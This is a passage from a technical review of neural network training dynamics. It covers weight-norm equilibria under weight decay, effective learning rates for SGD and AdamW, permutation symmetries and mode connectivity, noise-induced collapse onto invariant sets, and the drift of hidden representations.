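Learning-rate drops temporarily upset the balance. Dividing η by 10 immediately cuts the effective learning rate tenfold, but the weights then shrink, raising it until it is only √10 (about 3.2) times lower than before the drop. Li, Lyu and Arora use this recovery to explain why the error often gradually rises again after a drop. The recovery can take longer than the rest of the training. For the ImageNet schedule that Wan and colleagues used, their formula gives at least 58,000 steps after the first drop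 and 580,000 after the second, or about 12 and 115 epochs with batches of 256. In their experiment, the angular step recovered within 15 epochs after the first drop but never fully recovered after the later ones. When they also divided the weights by the fourth root of 10 at each drop, the angular step stayed close to its predicted value throughout.

### Momentum and Adam

Kosson, Messmer and Jaggi (2023), in *Rotational Equilibrium*, extended the calculation to other optimizers by treating training as a random walk in which noise dominates the gradient. With β for the momentum, their results and the growth laws above give:

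| Optimizer | Growth without decay | Equilibrium norm proportional to | Angular step at equilibrium |
|---|---|---|---|
| SGD | t^(1/4) | (η/λ)^(1/4) | √(2ηλ) |
| SGD with momentum | t^(1/4) | (η/((1 − β)λ))^(1/4) | √(2ηλ/(1 + β)) |
| AdamW | t^(1/2) | (η/λ)^(1/2) | √(2ηλ(1 − β)/(1 + β)) |

At equilibrium, momentum makes each step smaller but makes successive steps point in similar directions. With η = 0.1, λ = 0.0005 and momentum of 0.9, the angular step falls from 0.01 to 0.0073 radians, but the weights lose their old direction about ten times sooner than without momentum. AdamW's running average of gradients also makes its steps smaller and more similar in direction, but the two effects cancel, so the weights still need about 1/(ηλ) steps to lose their old direction.

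In AdamW, every neuron's weights turn at the same average speed. The older way of adding weight decay to Adam puts the decay term into the gradient, so Adam rescales it too. The equilibrium then depends on the size of the gradient, and some neurons turn faster than others. Kosson and colleagues attribute part of AdamW's advantage to this difference. They also built optimizers that fix the angular step directly, which gave the benefits of weight decay with much less need for learning-rate warmup.

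### How much of the old direction do the weights lose?

All the estimates of how much of their original direction the weights lose assume uncorrelated steps, but in real training the steps are correlated wherever the loss has a slope. After k steps, weight decay leaves only (1 − ηλ)ᵏ of the original weight vector, but the gradient restores the components that keep the loss low.

Li, Lyu and Arora trained a PreResNet-32, another image network, on CIFAR-10 for thousands of epochs. The distance between the weights at two points in training kept increasing with the time between them and reached about 39, roughly the norm of the weights. At that distance, the two weight vectors are about 60 degrees apart, whereas unrelated vectors of the same length would be nearly perpendicular and about 55 apart. Averaging the weights of two networks from the same run also raised test accuracy by about 2%, which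 doesn't happen with networks from different initial weights. The weights still had much of their early direction long after the function had settled into a steady state. The estimate of 1/(ηλ) steps is therefore best read as the time scale for flat directions, where no gradient restores what weight decay removes.

### Where scale invariance fails

Normalization makes many weights only approximately scale-invariant. Batch normalization adds a small constant ε to the variance before dividing, so the output depends on the weight norm when that norm is very small. Layer normalization cancels a change in scale only when it applies to the whole weight matrix, so doubling one neuron's weights changes that neuron's share of the layer's output. In a transformer, residual connections add each layer's output to a running sum, so doubling a layer's weights increases its share of that sum. The last layer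 usually has no normalization after it.

Increasing the norms of an attention head's query and key matrices also gives larger scores and sharper attention, unless the model normalizes the queries and keys. Jiachun Li describes a language model trained in low-precision arithmetic in which one head's queries and keys grew extremely large after about 86,000 steps. Training crashed without a limit on the largest singular direction, but continued when the same model had that limit.

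Weight norms can also grow without scale invariance. Random steps in high dimensions are nearly perpendicular to any given vector, so a random walk moves away from the origin, and its squared norm r² grows in proportion to the number of steps. Norm growth proportional to t^(1/2) is therefore weak evidence that a network is scale-invariant.

### Growth that lowers the loss

Weights can also grow because growth reduces the loss. Once a classifier without normalization gets every training example right, scaling up its outputs makes it more confident and lowers the cross-entropy loss, which never reaches zero. For a single weight w with loss e^(−w), gradient flow gives dw/dt = e^(−w), so w grows roughly as log t. With an optimizer that increases w by a fixed amount η at each step, w grows linearly.

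This growth occurs even with infinitely small steps and no noise, and it changes the function, whereas the Pythagorean growth of scale-invariant weights requires finite steps or noise and leaves the function unchanged. Measuring the component of the gradient along w distinguishes the two, because it is zero for scale-invariant weights. A normalized classifier can show both kinds of growth. Its hidden layers grow because gradient steps are perpendicular to their weights, while its output layer grows because a larger norm lowers the loss.

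Glentis, Li and Hong (2026), in *MuonGS*, give an example where the loss keeps falling in the direction away from the origin and Muon always steps straight that way, so the norm grows linearly. Their optimizer, MuonGS, removes the part of each step that points along the weights, which limits the norm's growth to the square root of the number of steps. They compared MuonGS with a version of Muon that keeps all norms fixed, on language models with 160 and 400 million weights. In long runs MuonGS reached lower validation perplexity, and it reached a given loss with the equivalent of up to 15% less training. Norm growth that comes only from steps perpendicular to the weights therefore doesn't have to harm training.

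### Norm growth in language models

In *Effects of Parameter Norm Growth During Transformer Training*, Merrill and colleagues (2020) found that the norm grew as t^(1/2) during the training of T5, an early large language model, and other transformers. This rate matches steps of fixed length, but also a plain random walk. They also proved that a network whose norm grows without limit approaches a "saturated" version of itself, whose internal states take discrete values. This changes the function the network computes, so their theory concerns weights whose length matters, and the growth they measured probably had several causes.

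A controlled comparison came in November 2026. Yu, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Your LR Schedule May Not Be Principled*, trained language models with Muon on 128 billion tokens of text. In some runs they used ordinary weight decay. In others they reset each block of weights to a fixed norm after every step, which they call weight-normalized training. Which method did better depended on the schedule:

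- With a cosine schedule, which lowers the learning rate throughout, the fixed-norm run started behind and finished ahead.
- With a schedule that holds the learning rate constant and lowers it only at the end, the fixed-norm run stayed behind.

Growth in the weight norm explains the difference. Under weight decay, the norm was still growing during the constant phase, so η/r fell while η stayed constant, and the loss fell faster. With the cosine schedule, the same growth lowered η/r too far too early.

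They then gave both methods the same effective learning rate, η/r, in every block at every step. When they copied the recorded norms into the fixed-norm run, the final losses differed by less than 0.0002. This also made the norms equal, so it barely tested scale invariance. In a stricter test, they left the norms different and adjusted only the learning rate, and the losses still differed by only a few thousandths. For these models, the norm therefore affected the loss almost entirely through the effective learning rate.

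Yu and colleagues also calculated that a 1/√t schedule turns fixed-norm weights towards their best direction fastest. Norm growth without weight decay produces the same decline. A version of this schedule adjusted to end at a chosen low value reduced the final training loss by about 0.01 compared with the cosine schedule, both in this model and in one with 35.7 billion weights.

Some designs keep the norm fixed. In *Learning Rate Transfer in Normalized Transformers*, Shigida, Hanin and Gromov (2026) study a transformer that normalizes its weight matrices before every step and needs neither weight decay nor warmup. They find that its best learning rate still changes with model size and training length, so fixing the norm doesn't remove the need to tune the learning rate.

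### Loss spikes when the weights get too short

Weight decay can also shrink the weights too far. The curvature of the loss at norm r is ρ/r², where ρ is the curvature at norm 1, so halving the norm makes the loss four times as sharp without changing the function. The curvature exceeds gradient descent's stability limit of 2/η when r falls below

√(ηρ/2).

With η = 0.1 and ρ = 20, this critical norm is 1. The equilibrium norm falls below the critical norm, and so becomes unstable, when ηλ exceeds 2G²/ρ². This can happen because of strong decay or weak gradients. If a network fits its training data almost perfectly, G approaches zero, and even mild weight decay eventually shrinks the weights below the critical norm. The loss then jumps, the large gradients increase the weight norm again, and the cycle can repeat. Li, Lyu and Arora saw this in a PreResNet-32 trained on 1,000 images with the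 full gradient at every step. The network easily reached 100% training accuracy but could not stay there.

Li, Zhou and Xu (2026), in *Weight-norm Criticality*, tested the idea in networks where only some of the weights are scale-invariant. Raising weight decay from 0 to 0.5 and then 1 made loss spikes more frequent in a transformer with 187 million weights. The same happened in small networks trained on MNIST with batch or layer normalization, but not in those that lacked normalization. To predict the spikes, Li, Zhou and Xu replaced ρ with the curvature along the gradient, because a step raises the loss only if the loss is too sharp in that direction. In networks with batch normalization, pronounced spikes coincided with periods when a layer's norm stayed below the resulting threshold.

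The formula for the critical norm applies to plain gradient descent. Adam has a different stability limit, so the transformer result is stronger evidence for the general mechanism than for the exact threshold.

### Weights as an ideal gas

The balance between growth and decay resembles a gas under pressure, with noise pushing the weights outward and weight decay pushing them in. Sadrtdinov, Lobacheva and colleagues (2025), in *Can Stationary Distributions of Scale-Invariant Neural Networks Be Described by the Thermodynamics*, made the comparison exact for a simplified model. They assumed that the gradient noise at norm 1 has the same variance σ² in every direction perpendicular to the weights. For a network with d weights, all scale-invariant, they defined:

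- pressure p as the weight decay λ,
- volume V as r²/2,
- temperature T as half the effective learning rate times σ².

The equilibrium norm then satisfies pV = RT with R = (d − 1)/2, which has the form of the ideal gas law. The probability of finding the weights in a given direction is proportional to e^(−L/T), just as the probability of a physical state depends on its energy. The gas law itself adds nothing to the balance derived above, since it is the same equation in different symbols. The new predictions concern the entropy S, which measures how widely the weights spread once training has reached a steady state. One of them is

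∂S/∂(ln η) − ∂S/∂(ln λ) = (d − 1)/2.

In thermodynamics, equations of this type are called Maxwell relations.

Sadrtdinov and colleagues tested the theory on a narrow ResNet-18 with 43,692 weights, trained on CIFAR-10 for a million steps at each setting. The norm matched the prediction except at large η and λ, where it was larger than predicted because the formula leaves out the full-data gradient. The entropy relation held to within about 3% after they smoothed the noisy estimates.

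The theory's assumptions did not hold, however. The noise was not equally strong in all directions, so the loss could no longer serve as the energy. The noise strength σ² also changed with the training settings, mainly with the product ηλ, so a gas law with one fixed noise strength fails. Oddly, the entropy relation still held.

### What follows from symmetry alone

*Finite-step statistical mechanics of scale-invariant learning* (Itin, October 2026) gave the explanation. If an SGD run is repeated with the same batches, but with the learning rate η multiplied by α, the weight decay λ divided by α, and initial weights √α times as long, the new weights remain exactly √α times the old ones, and both networks compute the same function at every step. This happens because the factor 1 − ηλ stays the same and each step becomes √α times as long, since the gradient is √α times smaller at the longer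 weights but the learning rate is α times larger. For example, a run with η = 0.1 and λ = 0.0005 matches one with η = 1 and λ = 0.00005 whose initial weights are 3.16 times as long.

Enlarging a cloud of points by √α in d − 1 dimensions adds ½(d − 1)·ln α to its entropy, whatever its shape. This entropy relation does not require a particular kind of noise, small steps or thermal equilibrium. The same scaling explains why the measurement could succeed with only 1,000 sampled weight vectors in more than 43,000 dimensions. The estimate uses distances between samples, which also grow by √α, so its errors largely cancel in the comparison.

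The same argument covers momentum, and it still works if the network has a trained output layer that isn't scale-invariant, as long as that layer keeps its own learning rate and weight decay. For AdamW without its small stabilizing constant, the weights have to be α times as long instead of √α, and the right-hand side of the entropy relation becomes d − 1. Itin also proves an exact form of the norm balance for SGD,

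(2ηλ − η²λ²)·E[r²] = η²·E[‖g‖²],

where E is the average over the steady state. Here g is the whole batch gradient, including the part that the ideal-gas formula leaves out.

A steady state that satisfies these equations can be far from thermal equilibrium. In equilibrium, a recording of the weights would have the same statistics if played backwards. In a simplified model with a quadratic loss and Gaussian noise, Itin shows that SGD has this property only if the curvature and noise matrices, suitably rescaled, share the same principal directions. Otherwise the weights circulate, passing through some sequences of states more often than through the reverse sequences, while the norm and the average loss stay constant. Measurements on convolutional networks trained on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 also differed between forward and reversed time, but they covered limited periods in which the networks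 may not have fully settled.

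## Do networks wander between permuted copies of themselves?

Nobody appears to have observed a network move from one permuted copy of itself to another during training, and the few relevant measurements suggest that units almost never swap places late in the run. Noise can, however, make two units identical or shrink a unit's weights to zero, and then keep the weights there even though the loss would be lower elsewhere.

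### A swap is a jump

Permutations and sign flips are discrete symmetries, so they give the weights no direction to move along and have no conserved quantity or noise equilibrium. Flipping the sign of all the incoming and outgoing weights of a tanh unit leaves the network's function unchanged, but halfway along the straight line to the flipped copy, all those weights are zero and the unit contributes nothing. Halfway to a copy with two units swapped, both units have the average of their original weights. A layer of 100 tanh units has about 10¹⁸⁸ equivalent copies, counting both permutations and sign flips.

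At these halfway points the two units are identical, so swapping them changes nothing. Şimşek, Ged and colleagues proved in *Geometry of the Loss Landscape in Overparameterized Neural Networks* (2021) that gradient flow never reaches a setting with two identical units in finite time unless it starts at one. If each unit had only one weight, the units would sit on a line and could never change their order. Real units have many weights, so two of them can pass around each other without coinciding. The remaining obstacle is that the loss usually rises along the way.

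### Duplicate units open a flat path

Two units with identical incoming weights create a continuous flat direction, since only the sum of their outgoing weights matters. Outgoing weights of 1 and 2 can become 0 and 3, or −5 and 8, without changing the network's output. If the next layer has n units, there are n sums to preserve, so there are n flat dimensions.

Brea, Simsek and colleagues (2019), in *Weight-space symmetry in deep networks gives rise to permutation saddles*, used this freedom to build a path between copies:

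1. Bring the incoming weights of two units together in small steps, and let gradient descent adjust everything else after each step.
2. When the incoming weights coincide, shift the outgoing weights at constant loss until they are equal too.
3. Exchange the two labels, which now changes nothing, and retrace the path.

If the path starts at an isolated minimum, the loss has to rise along the way, so the path crosses a saddle, a point with zero gradient from which the loss falls in at least one direction. The point where the two units meet may be that saddle. Brea and colleagues also showed that once one pair has merged, the whole layer can be reordered without any further change in loss. All of one duplicate's outgoing weight shifts to the other, so the first no longer affects the output. Its incoming weights can then change freely until they match those of a third unit. The third unit's outgoing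 weight then shifts to the duplicate, which frees the third unit's incoming weights to change, and repeating these steps reorders the layer.

Şimşek and colleagues studied networks just wide enough to reach zero loss, with solutions that are unique up to reordering of the units. They proved that adding one unit to each layer joins all the separate minima into one connected manifold, so the network can move between permuted copies of itself without raising the loss. For example, a network that needs three units has six isolated minima, and adding a fourth unit produces 60 flat pieces that are all connected. The proof covers smooth activation functions but not ReLUs.

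Many networks have a flat route between permuted copies, but there is reason to doubt that noise would follow it. Suppose a network with one hidden layer and one output has two duplicate neurons with outgoing weights a₁ and a₂. The sum of the loss's curvatures then contains a term proportional to a₁² + a₂². If the weights add up to 3, a₁² + a₂² is 9 when they are 0 and 3, 5 when they are 1 and 2, and 4.5 when they are equal. Label noise moves weights towards a lower sum of curvatures, so along this line it should make the two weights more equal, whereas a handover needs one weight to reach zero.

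### Matching separately trained networks

Most of what researchers know about permuted copies comes from comparing separate runs. They train two networks from different random initial weights, average the trained weights in varying proportions, and measure the barrier, which is the largest amount by which an averaged network's loss exceeds the same weighted average of the two original losses. The barrier is usually high unless the units are matched first, because averaging otherwise mixes unrelated units.

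Entezari and colleagues conjectured in 2021 that most networks found by SGD would have no barrier between them if their units were suitably reordered. Ainsworth, Hayase and Srinivasa supported this in *Git Re-Basin* (2022) with the first barrier-free line between two independently trained ResNets. One of their methods, weight matching, searches for the reordering that brings the two sets of weights closest together. It needed wide networks, such as the ResNet-20 widened 32 times that Ito, Yamada and colleagues mention in *Do We Really Need Permutations?* (2025).

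Permutations are not enough for transformers. Theus, Cabodi and colleagues (2025), in *Generalized Linear Mode Connectivity for Transformers*, trained small image transformers and small versions of the language model GPT-2. They got much lower barriers when they also rotated the vector that each layer reads from and adds to:

| Model and data | No matching | Permutations only | With rotations |
|---|---|---|---|
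| Image transformer, CIFAR-10 | 1.69 | 0.45 | 0.00 |
| Image transformer, CIFAR-100 | 2.46 | 0.53 | 0.00 |
| Small GPT-2, books | 4.35 | 1.58 | 0.41 |

(For scale, guessing uniformly among the ten classes of CIFAR-10 gives a loss of 2.3.)

Sign flips also matter when aligning networks. *Signed-Permutation Coordinate Transport for RMSNorm Transformers* (2026) reports a barrier of 1.68 between two language models with 10 million weights. Permutations lowered it to 0.66, and permutations combined with sign flips lowered it to 0.42. In a controlled test where the correct alignment was known, applying the correct permutation without the sign flips raised the barrier from 6.14 to 7.69, because weights of opposite sign cancelled. Adding the sign flips removed the barrier.

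*Scaling Linear Mode Connectivity and Merging to Billion Parameter Pretrained Transformers* extends matching to much larger models. For Pythia with 160 million weights, matching by weight similarity only lowered the barrier from 6.28 to 6.04. Training the rotations and other continuous transformations of both networks to reduce the loss along the line between them lowered the barrier to 0.18, and to 0.23 for the model with a billion weights. The permutations were fixed during this training, and letting them change too made no difference. The barrier was also low for Pythia with 6.9 billion weights but much higher for OLMo-7B, a model of similar size, so the barrier doesn't depend on size alone.

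It is tempting to conclude that separately trained networks are roughly the same network in a different order. Ito and colleagues' work on width gives a reason for caution. They found that very wide networks have low-loss lines between them with no reordering at all, provided one rescales the outputs before turning them into probabilities. Ito, Chijiwa and Kumagai (2026), in *Permutation-Based Pre-trained Model Merging via Reciprocal Orthogonality*, explain how. In a wide enough layer, each network's weights give almost no response to the other network's activity, so the two computations run side by side in the averaged network. Layer ℓ then outputs

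λ^ℓ · (output of network A) + (1 − λ)^ℓ · (output of network B),

where λ is A's share of the average. The signal shrinks with depth, and the rescaling corrects for that. By choosing permutations that reduce interference, Ito and colleagues got the same effect in narrower networks, and by adding the weights they even combined a network trained on handwritten digits with one trained on pictures of clothing. A low barrier can therefore mean that two different networks fit into the same weights, not that their units correspond.

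### Has a single run ever crossed?

Matching compares the ends of different runs, so it doesn't directly measure movement within one. Laurent, Aldea and Franchi (2023) tested this movement most directly in *A Symmetry-Aware Exploration of Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors*. They sorted the units of each layer by their largest weight at each recorded training step and measured how much the order changed from one step to the next. In a network with 392 weights trained on MNIST, changes were rare and clustered around moments of instability. In a ResNet-18, the order changed a lot while the learning rate was high. Late in training, neither network showed any particular sign of permuting.

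The test is better at ruling out crossings than at detecting them. A network that arrives at a permuted copy of itself must have a different sort order, so a stable order means no crossing. But a tiny update can swap the ranks of two units whose largest weights are nearly equal, without bringing the network closer to another copy. The reshuffling at high learning rates could consist entirely of such swaps.

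Indirect evidence also suggests that networks do not wander between permuted copies of themselves. *Simultaneous linear connectivity of neural networks modulo permutation* (2024) reports that one permutation, usually computed at the end of training, aligns two runs at every earlier checkpoint. If units in one run had swapped places halfway through, a permutation fitted at the end should fail to align the checkpoints from before the swap. Li, Lyu and Arora improved accuracy by averaging distant checkpoints of one run, which is also hard to reconcile with large-scale reordering.

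Networks can move far enough to reach a permuted copy of themselves. If a layer has 100 units of similar size with unrelated weights, swapping two of them moves the layer's weights by about a fifth of their total norm. The weights of Li, Lyu and Arora's PreResNet-32 moved by about their full norm. But there are only 4,950 such swaps, and each leads to an isolated point in a space with thousands of dimensions or more, so a path that wanders without a target will almost certainly miss them all.

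### Sets that SGD cannot leave

Chen, Kunin and colleagues (2023), in *Stochastic Collapse*, studied what happens at the halfway points themselves. They call a set of weight settings invariant if SGD can never leave it once inside, whatever the batches, the batch size or the learning rate. Two kinds occur in almost every network:

- **Identical units.** If two units in a layer have the same incoming weights, bias and outgoing weights, every batch gives them the same gradient, so they stay identical.
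- **Vanished units.** If all of a unit's weights are zero and its activation function gives zero for an input of zero, every batch gradient for that unit is zero.

A hidden layer with 100 units has 4,950 sets of the first kind, one for each pair of units, and 100 of the second. The first kind requires the two units' outgoing weights to match, because duplicates with different outgoing weights receive different gradients on their incoming weights and can separate again.

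Both kinds are mirrors of a symmetry. Let u be half the difference between two units' weights. Swapping the units turns u into −u without changing the loss on any example, so every example's loss is symmetric around the mirror u = 0 and has zero slope across it. Near the mirror, the slope and the gradient noise across it both grow in proportion to u. An SGD step therefore multiplies u by a random factor. In one dimension this factor is 1 − ηh, where η is the learning rate and h is the curvature on the current batch.

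### How noise can hold a network at a saddle

Suppose the learning rate is 0.1 and batches have a curvature of 4 or −4.2, equally often. The average curvature is −0.1, so u = 0 is a maximum of the loss in this direction, and gradient descent on all the data multiplies u by 1.01 per step. Each SGD step multiplies u by 0.6 or 1.42, so one step of each kind multiplies it by 0.852. After 100 steps, a typical run is at about 1/3,000 of its starting distance from the mirror, but the average distance over all runs is 2.7 times the starting distance because of a few extreme runs.

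The continuous version of this process is geometric Brownian motion, familiar as a model of share prices:

dθ = μθ dt + ζθ dW,

where μ is the average growth rate, ζ the strength of the noise and W ordinary Brownian motion. The logarithm of θ changes at an average rate of μ − ζ²/2, so a typical path shrinks to zero whenever μ is less than ζ²/2, even if μ is positive. Losses count for more than gains here: a 40% loss takes a 67% gain to undo.

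Near an invariant point at θ = 0, SGD in one dimension behaves in this way, with μ = −L″(0) and ζ² = D″(0). D(θ) is half the variance that the noise adds per unit of time, with 1/η steps as the unit, and it is proportional to the learning rate divided by the batch size. Chen and colleagues prove that the point attracts nearby weights if

L″(0) + ½D″(0) > 0

and does not if the sum is negative. Positive curvature helps, but strong enough noise can outweigh negative curvature. SGD can then settle at a saddle or even a maximum of the loss, as Ziyin and colleagues had already shown with constructed examples in 2022. This includes saddles of the kind that Brea and colleagues found between permuted copies. Noise can thus bring a network to the border between two copies and keep it there.

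The clearest illustration is the loss ¼(θ² − μ)² with μ positive, which has minima at ±√μ and a local maximum at zero. If the noise has strength ζθ and ζ is small, runs gather around the two minima. As ζ grows, they spread towards zero, and once ζ² reaches 2μ, they all collapse onto the maximum.

For a single unit w₂σ(w₁x) trained with label noise of amplitude ζ, the condition compares noise with signal. The unit's weights collapse to zero if

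½σ′(0)ηζ² > |Σxᵢyᵢ| / Σxᵢ².

The right-hand side measures the strength of the signal in the data that the unit could learn. If it is 1, the activation function has slope 1 at zero and η is 0.01, then ζ² has to exceed 200, so only weak signals are likely to disappear at ordinary noise levels. Chen and colleagues find the same kind of threshold in a two-layer linear network which, under simplifying assumptions, never learns a pattern weaker than ½ηζ². Lowering the learning rate lowers the threshold, but a weight that is already very close to zero takes a long time to move away, and each tenfold decrease in its distance from zero adds the same amount of time.

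The condition is harder to meet when each unit has many weights. A random kick at a right angle to u makes u longer, just as perpendicular steps lengthen the weights before a normalization layer. Ramachandran and Sra (2026), in *Percolation Dynamics in Optimization*, calculate that noise of equal strength in k directions can trap units on its own only if k is less than 2. With two or more directions, the slope of the loss or weight decay must help trap them, or the noise must be much stronger in some directions than in others. Gradient noise is usually uneven, but the one-dimensional condition is still unreliable for a unit with hundreds of weights. For many dimensions, Chen and colleagues prove only a sufficient condition, and their proof applies to a continuous approximation of SGD.

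### Vanishing and duplicate units in image networks

Chen and colleagues looked for collapse in a VGG-16 trained on CIFAR-10 and a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-100. They replaced the ReLUs with the smooth function GELU, because ReLUs' rescaling symmetry may create further invariant sets. They counted a unit as vanished if its incoming and outgoing weights were below 10% of the largest norm in its layer, and two units as identical if they differed by no more than about 10% of their norms. Two unrelated vectors in a high-dimensional space would differ by about 140% of their norms, so such pairs would not arise by chance.

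Several layers contained large clusters of near-identical units after training. Units with similar incoming weights also had similar outgoing weights, as the theory requires. Higher learning rates generally left fewer independent units. In the VGG-16, the fraction of independent units dropped sharply where the layers widen from 256 to 512 channels.

Changing the batch size affected the number of independent units in complicated ways that did not fully match the theory. In the theory, the noise strength depends only on the ratio of learning rate to batch size, so smaller batches should act like higher learning rates.

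In another experiment, the collapse continued after the loss had stopped falling. At a learning rate of 0.1, training loss and test accuracy had levelled off by step 10,000. The longer the networks then stayed at 0.1 before a drop to 0.01, the fewer independent units they had and the higher their test accuracy after the drop. Chen and colleagues attribute the gain to the collapse. The timing is consistent with this, but a longer noisy phase also gives the noise-induced flow more time to reach flatter solutions, and the experiment doesn't separate the two effects.

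Ramachandran and Sra also predict that, in networks with nested symmetries, whole groups of units merge at once rather than unit by unit. They report the expected sequence of merges in small networks and in a transformer trained on modular arithmetic, though the statistical support varies between cases. They also give conditions under which the trapping extends to Adam and AdamW, and observe that weight decay drives merging in AdamW.

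### Units that are almost identical

Training for a finite time brings units close together but doesn't make them identical, so it matters whether they can separate again. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) answer this question in *Rare Gate Disagreements Can Limit Plasticity* for a network with two ReLU units and two inputs. The network first learns a task that makes both units point the same way, while weight decay shrinks the angle δ between them. It then has to learn a second task that requires them to point in opposite directions.

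Gradient flow easily separates two similar ReLU units. With a weight decay of 0.05, this takes about 8.5% as long as the first task lasted. SGD can fail to separate them for a time that grows exponentially with 1/η. When the units are at an angle δ, one is on and the other off for only a fraction δ/π of inputs, and only those inputs push them apart. On all other inputs, the two units receive the same linear update, and their difference shrinks on average. If no batch contains one of the rare inputs in time, the units become so similar that later batches are even less likely to contain one.

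With batches of 16, a learning rate of 0.001 and a weight decay of 0.05, once the angle is below about 0.00001 radians, SGD will sample fewer than one such input on average in all future training. In a simulation with these settings, Zhao and colleagues trained on the first task for 400,000 steps. Gradient descent on the full distribution of inputs then learned the second task in roughly 34,000 steps, while four SGD runs made no progress.

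Chen and colleagues' local criterion can't predict this outcome because it applies only on the mirror itself, where it always predicts capture, while whether the units escape depends on how close they already are. The cause also differs, since here weight decay and the first task bring the units together, and random batches just don't separate them. For any fixed length of training on the first task, SGD with a small enough learning rate does recover. The proof covers only about 1% of random initial weights, so it shows that SGD can get stuck in this way, but not how often larger networks do.

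## Do internal representations or behaviour change along the way?

A network's internal representations, the patterns of activity that inputs produce in its hidden layers, can change completely while its outputs stay the same. In simple networks, SGD noise slowly rotates these representations at random. Behaviour on new inputs can also change after a network has fitted all its training examples, but only when the weights move along flat directions that depend on the training data. The size of this change varies widely between experiments.

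### A random walk with no resting point

Noise moves the weights to an equilibrium along rescaling directions, but there may be no equilibrium along rotations. In *Stochastic Gradient Descent-Induced Drift of Representation in a Two-Layer Neural Network*, Pashakhanloo and Koulakov (2023) studied a linear network that multiplies its input x by a matrix U and then by a matrix W. It learns to reproduce its input from one new example per step, with weight decay of strength γ. Without weight decay, inserting any invertible matrix and its inverse between the layers would not change the loss. Weight decay makes the loss depend on the size of the weights, which stretching changes, so only rotations still leave the loss unchanged.

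Rotating the representations of all inputs together preserves their lengths and the angles between them but changes the response of each hidden unit. All the rotated solutions have the same loss and curvature, so nothing favours one over another, and the weights move among them in a random walk.

SGD noise has no component along a symmetric direction, so no single step rotates the weights, but a sequence of steps can. A falling cat turns over in much the same way, with no net spin, by bending and twisting its body in the right order. One step pushes the weights off the solution manifold and slightly distorts the representations. Later steps act on the distorted network. By the time the loss has pulled the weights back, the representations have regained their shape but are slightly rotated.

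This detour makes the random walk very slow. The rotation in one step is proportional to the learning rate η and to the distance ρ between the weights and the manifold. Jitter around the manifold gives ρ² a mean proportional to η, so the mean square rotation per step is proportional to η³. If the noise had a component along the manifold, it would be proportional to η². A large rotation takes on the order of 1/η³ steps, so halving the learning rate makes it take eight times as many. With η = 0.01 that is a million steps, ignoring constant factors, compared with 10,000 for the noise-induced flow. Any steady flow should therefore be over before this diffusion becomes noticeable.

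For n independent Gaussian inputs of variance 1, the mean squared angle that a representation turns through in t steps is

η³γ⁴(n − 1)(n + 2)t / (8(1 − γ)),

as long as the angle is small. With three inputs and η and γ both 0.1, that is a typical turn of about 7 degrees in 100,000 steps. With η = 0.01 it is 0.2 degrees. Weight decay appears to the fourth power because the network could otherwise fit its task exactly. The only gradients left at the solution come from the conflict between weight decay and the task, so they are proportional to γ.

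In a network with 10 inputs and 20 hidden units, the solution manifold has 145 dimensions, but SGD noise makes the weights diffuse along only 45 of them. These 45 are rotations of the representations within the 10-dimensional space they already occupy. Pashakhanloo and Koulakov confirmed the predicted diffusion rates by starting more than 10,000 simulated networks from the same solution and measuring how far their representations rotated.

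### Noise from ignored inputs

Most networks have to ignore part of their input. Pashakhanloo (2025), in *Contribution of task-irrelevant stimuli to drift of neural representations*, found that the ignored part keeps rotating the representations of the rest. The simplest example is a single layer y = Wx with n inputs and m < n outputs. It is trained with Oja's rule, which strengthens connections between units that are active together and keeps the weights bounded. The layer learns to pass on the m directions in which its inputs vary most and to ignore the other n − m. Its outputs are the representation, and any rotation of them is an equally good solution.

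Each input has a part x∥ that the layer passes on and a part x⊥ that it ignores. At a solution, one example changes the weights by

ΔW = ηW x∥ x⊥ᵀ.

If either part is zero, the weights don't change. Most examples contain both parts, so they make the layer respond slightly to a direction it should ignore. Later examples remove this response but leave the weights with a small net rotation.

Suppose that the inputs have variance 1 in each direction that matters and a small variance λ in each ignored direction. The diffusion rate, defined as half the mean squared angle per step, is then approximately

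D = η³λ²(m − 1)(n − m)/8.

One factor of λ comes from the jitter that the ignored inputs cause, and the other comes from the later examples that turn the jitter into a rotation. Doubling the variance of the ignored inputs makes the rotation four times as fast. With 30 outputs, increasing the number of inputs from 50 to 80 raises the number of ignored directions from 20 to 50, which makes the rotation 2.5 times as fast.

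Pashakhanloo derived similar formulas for three other networks. One uses a more biologically plausible learning rule. Another is a linear autoencoder, which SGD trains to reproduce its input through a hidden layer too small to carry all of it. Its rate is a quarter of the one above, with the size of the hidden layer in place of m. The third is a two-layer network that SGD trains, with weight decay, to produce given targets. If k input directions matter for the targets and each matters equally, its rate is about

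η³γ⁴(k − 1)(k + 2 + (n − k)λ/2)/16.

This rate stays above zero without any ignored inputs, because weight decay alone produces some noise, as in the earlier model.

In an autoencoder with two hidden units trained on MNIST, the representations of ten digits rotated around the origin between steps 16,000 and 100,000, roughly as a rigid body. Pashakhanloo also reduced the images to 20 numbers each and varied the number of units in the representation layer. With more units, the rotation first became faster, because there were more directions to rotate in, and then slower, because the layer left out less of the input. It stopped at 20 units, when the layer could represent the whole input. The measured rates closely matched the theory.

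A nonlinear network gave a similar result, though only in simulation. It received a position on a ring along with six irrelevant noise inputs and had to report the position. Each of its ten hidden units came to respond to one stretch of the ring. With further training these stretches moved, while the similarity between the representations of any two positions stayed stable. Stronger noise made the representations change faster. A nonlinear layer lacks the rotation symmetry of a linear one, so the representations' freedom to change probably comes from the task, in which many arrangements of the units cover the ring equally well.

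Noise added directly to the weights, like that of unreliable synapses in a brain, has a component along the manifold, so it causes diffusion directly. This diffusion is equally fast in every rotational direction and only speeds up as the layer grows. Very little of this noise is enough to outweigh the effect of ignored inputs. For example, in a layer with five inputs and three outputs, trained with Oja's rule at η = 0.01 and with a variance of 0.1 in the ignored directions, random changes of about 0.0001 per weight per step rotate the representations as fast as the data do. With the data alone, a rotation of one radian would take about 100 million steps. Diffusion along rotations is well established in theory and in small simulations, but it may be too slow to matter in many ordinary training runs.

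### How free are the hidden representations?

Weight changes other than rotations can also leave the loss unchanged. In *Not all solutions are created equal*, Braun, Grant and Saxe (2025) described every solution of a two-layer linear network with input weights W₁ and output weights W₂, regardless of training method. They grouped the solutions by what each minimizes besides the training loss. In the table, X contains all the training inputs, so W₁X contains their representations.

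| Solutions | Quantity minimized | Hidden representations |
|---|---|---|
| General | none | almost arbitrary |
| Least-squares | size of the product W₂W₁ | almost arbitrary |
| Minimum representation norm | ‖W₁X‖² + ‖W₂‖² | fixed except for rotations and reflections |
| Minimum weight norm | ‖W₁‖² + ‖W₂‖² | fixed except for rotations and reflections |

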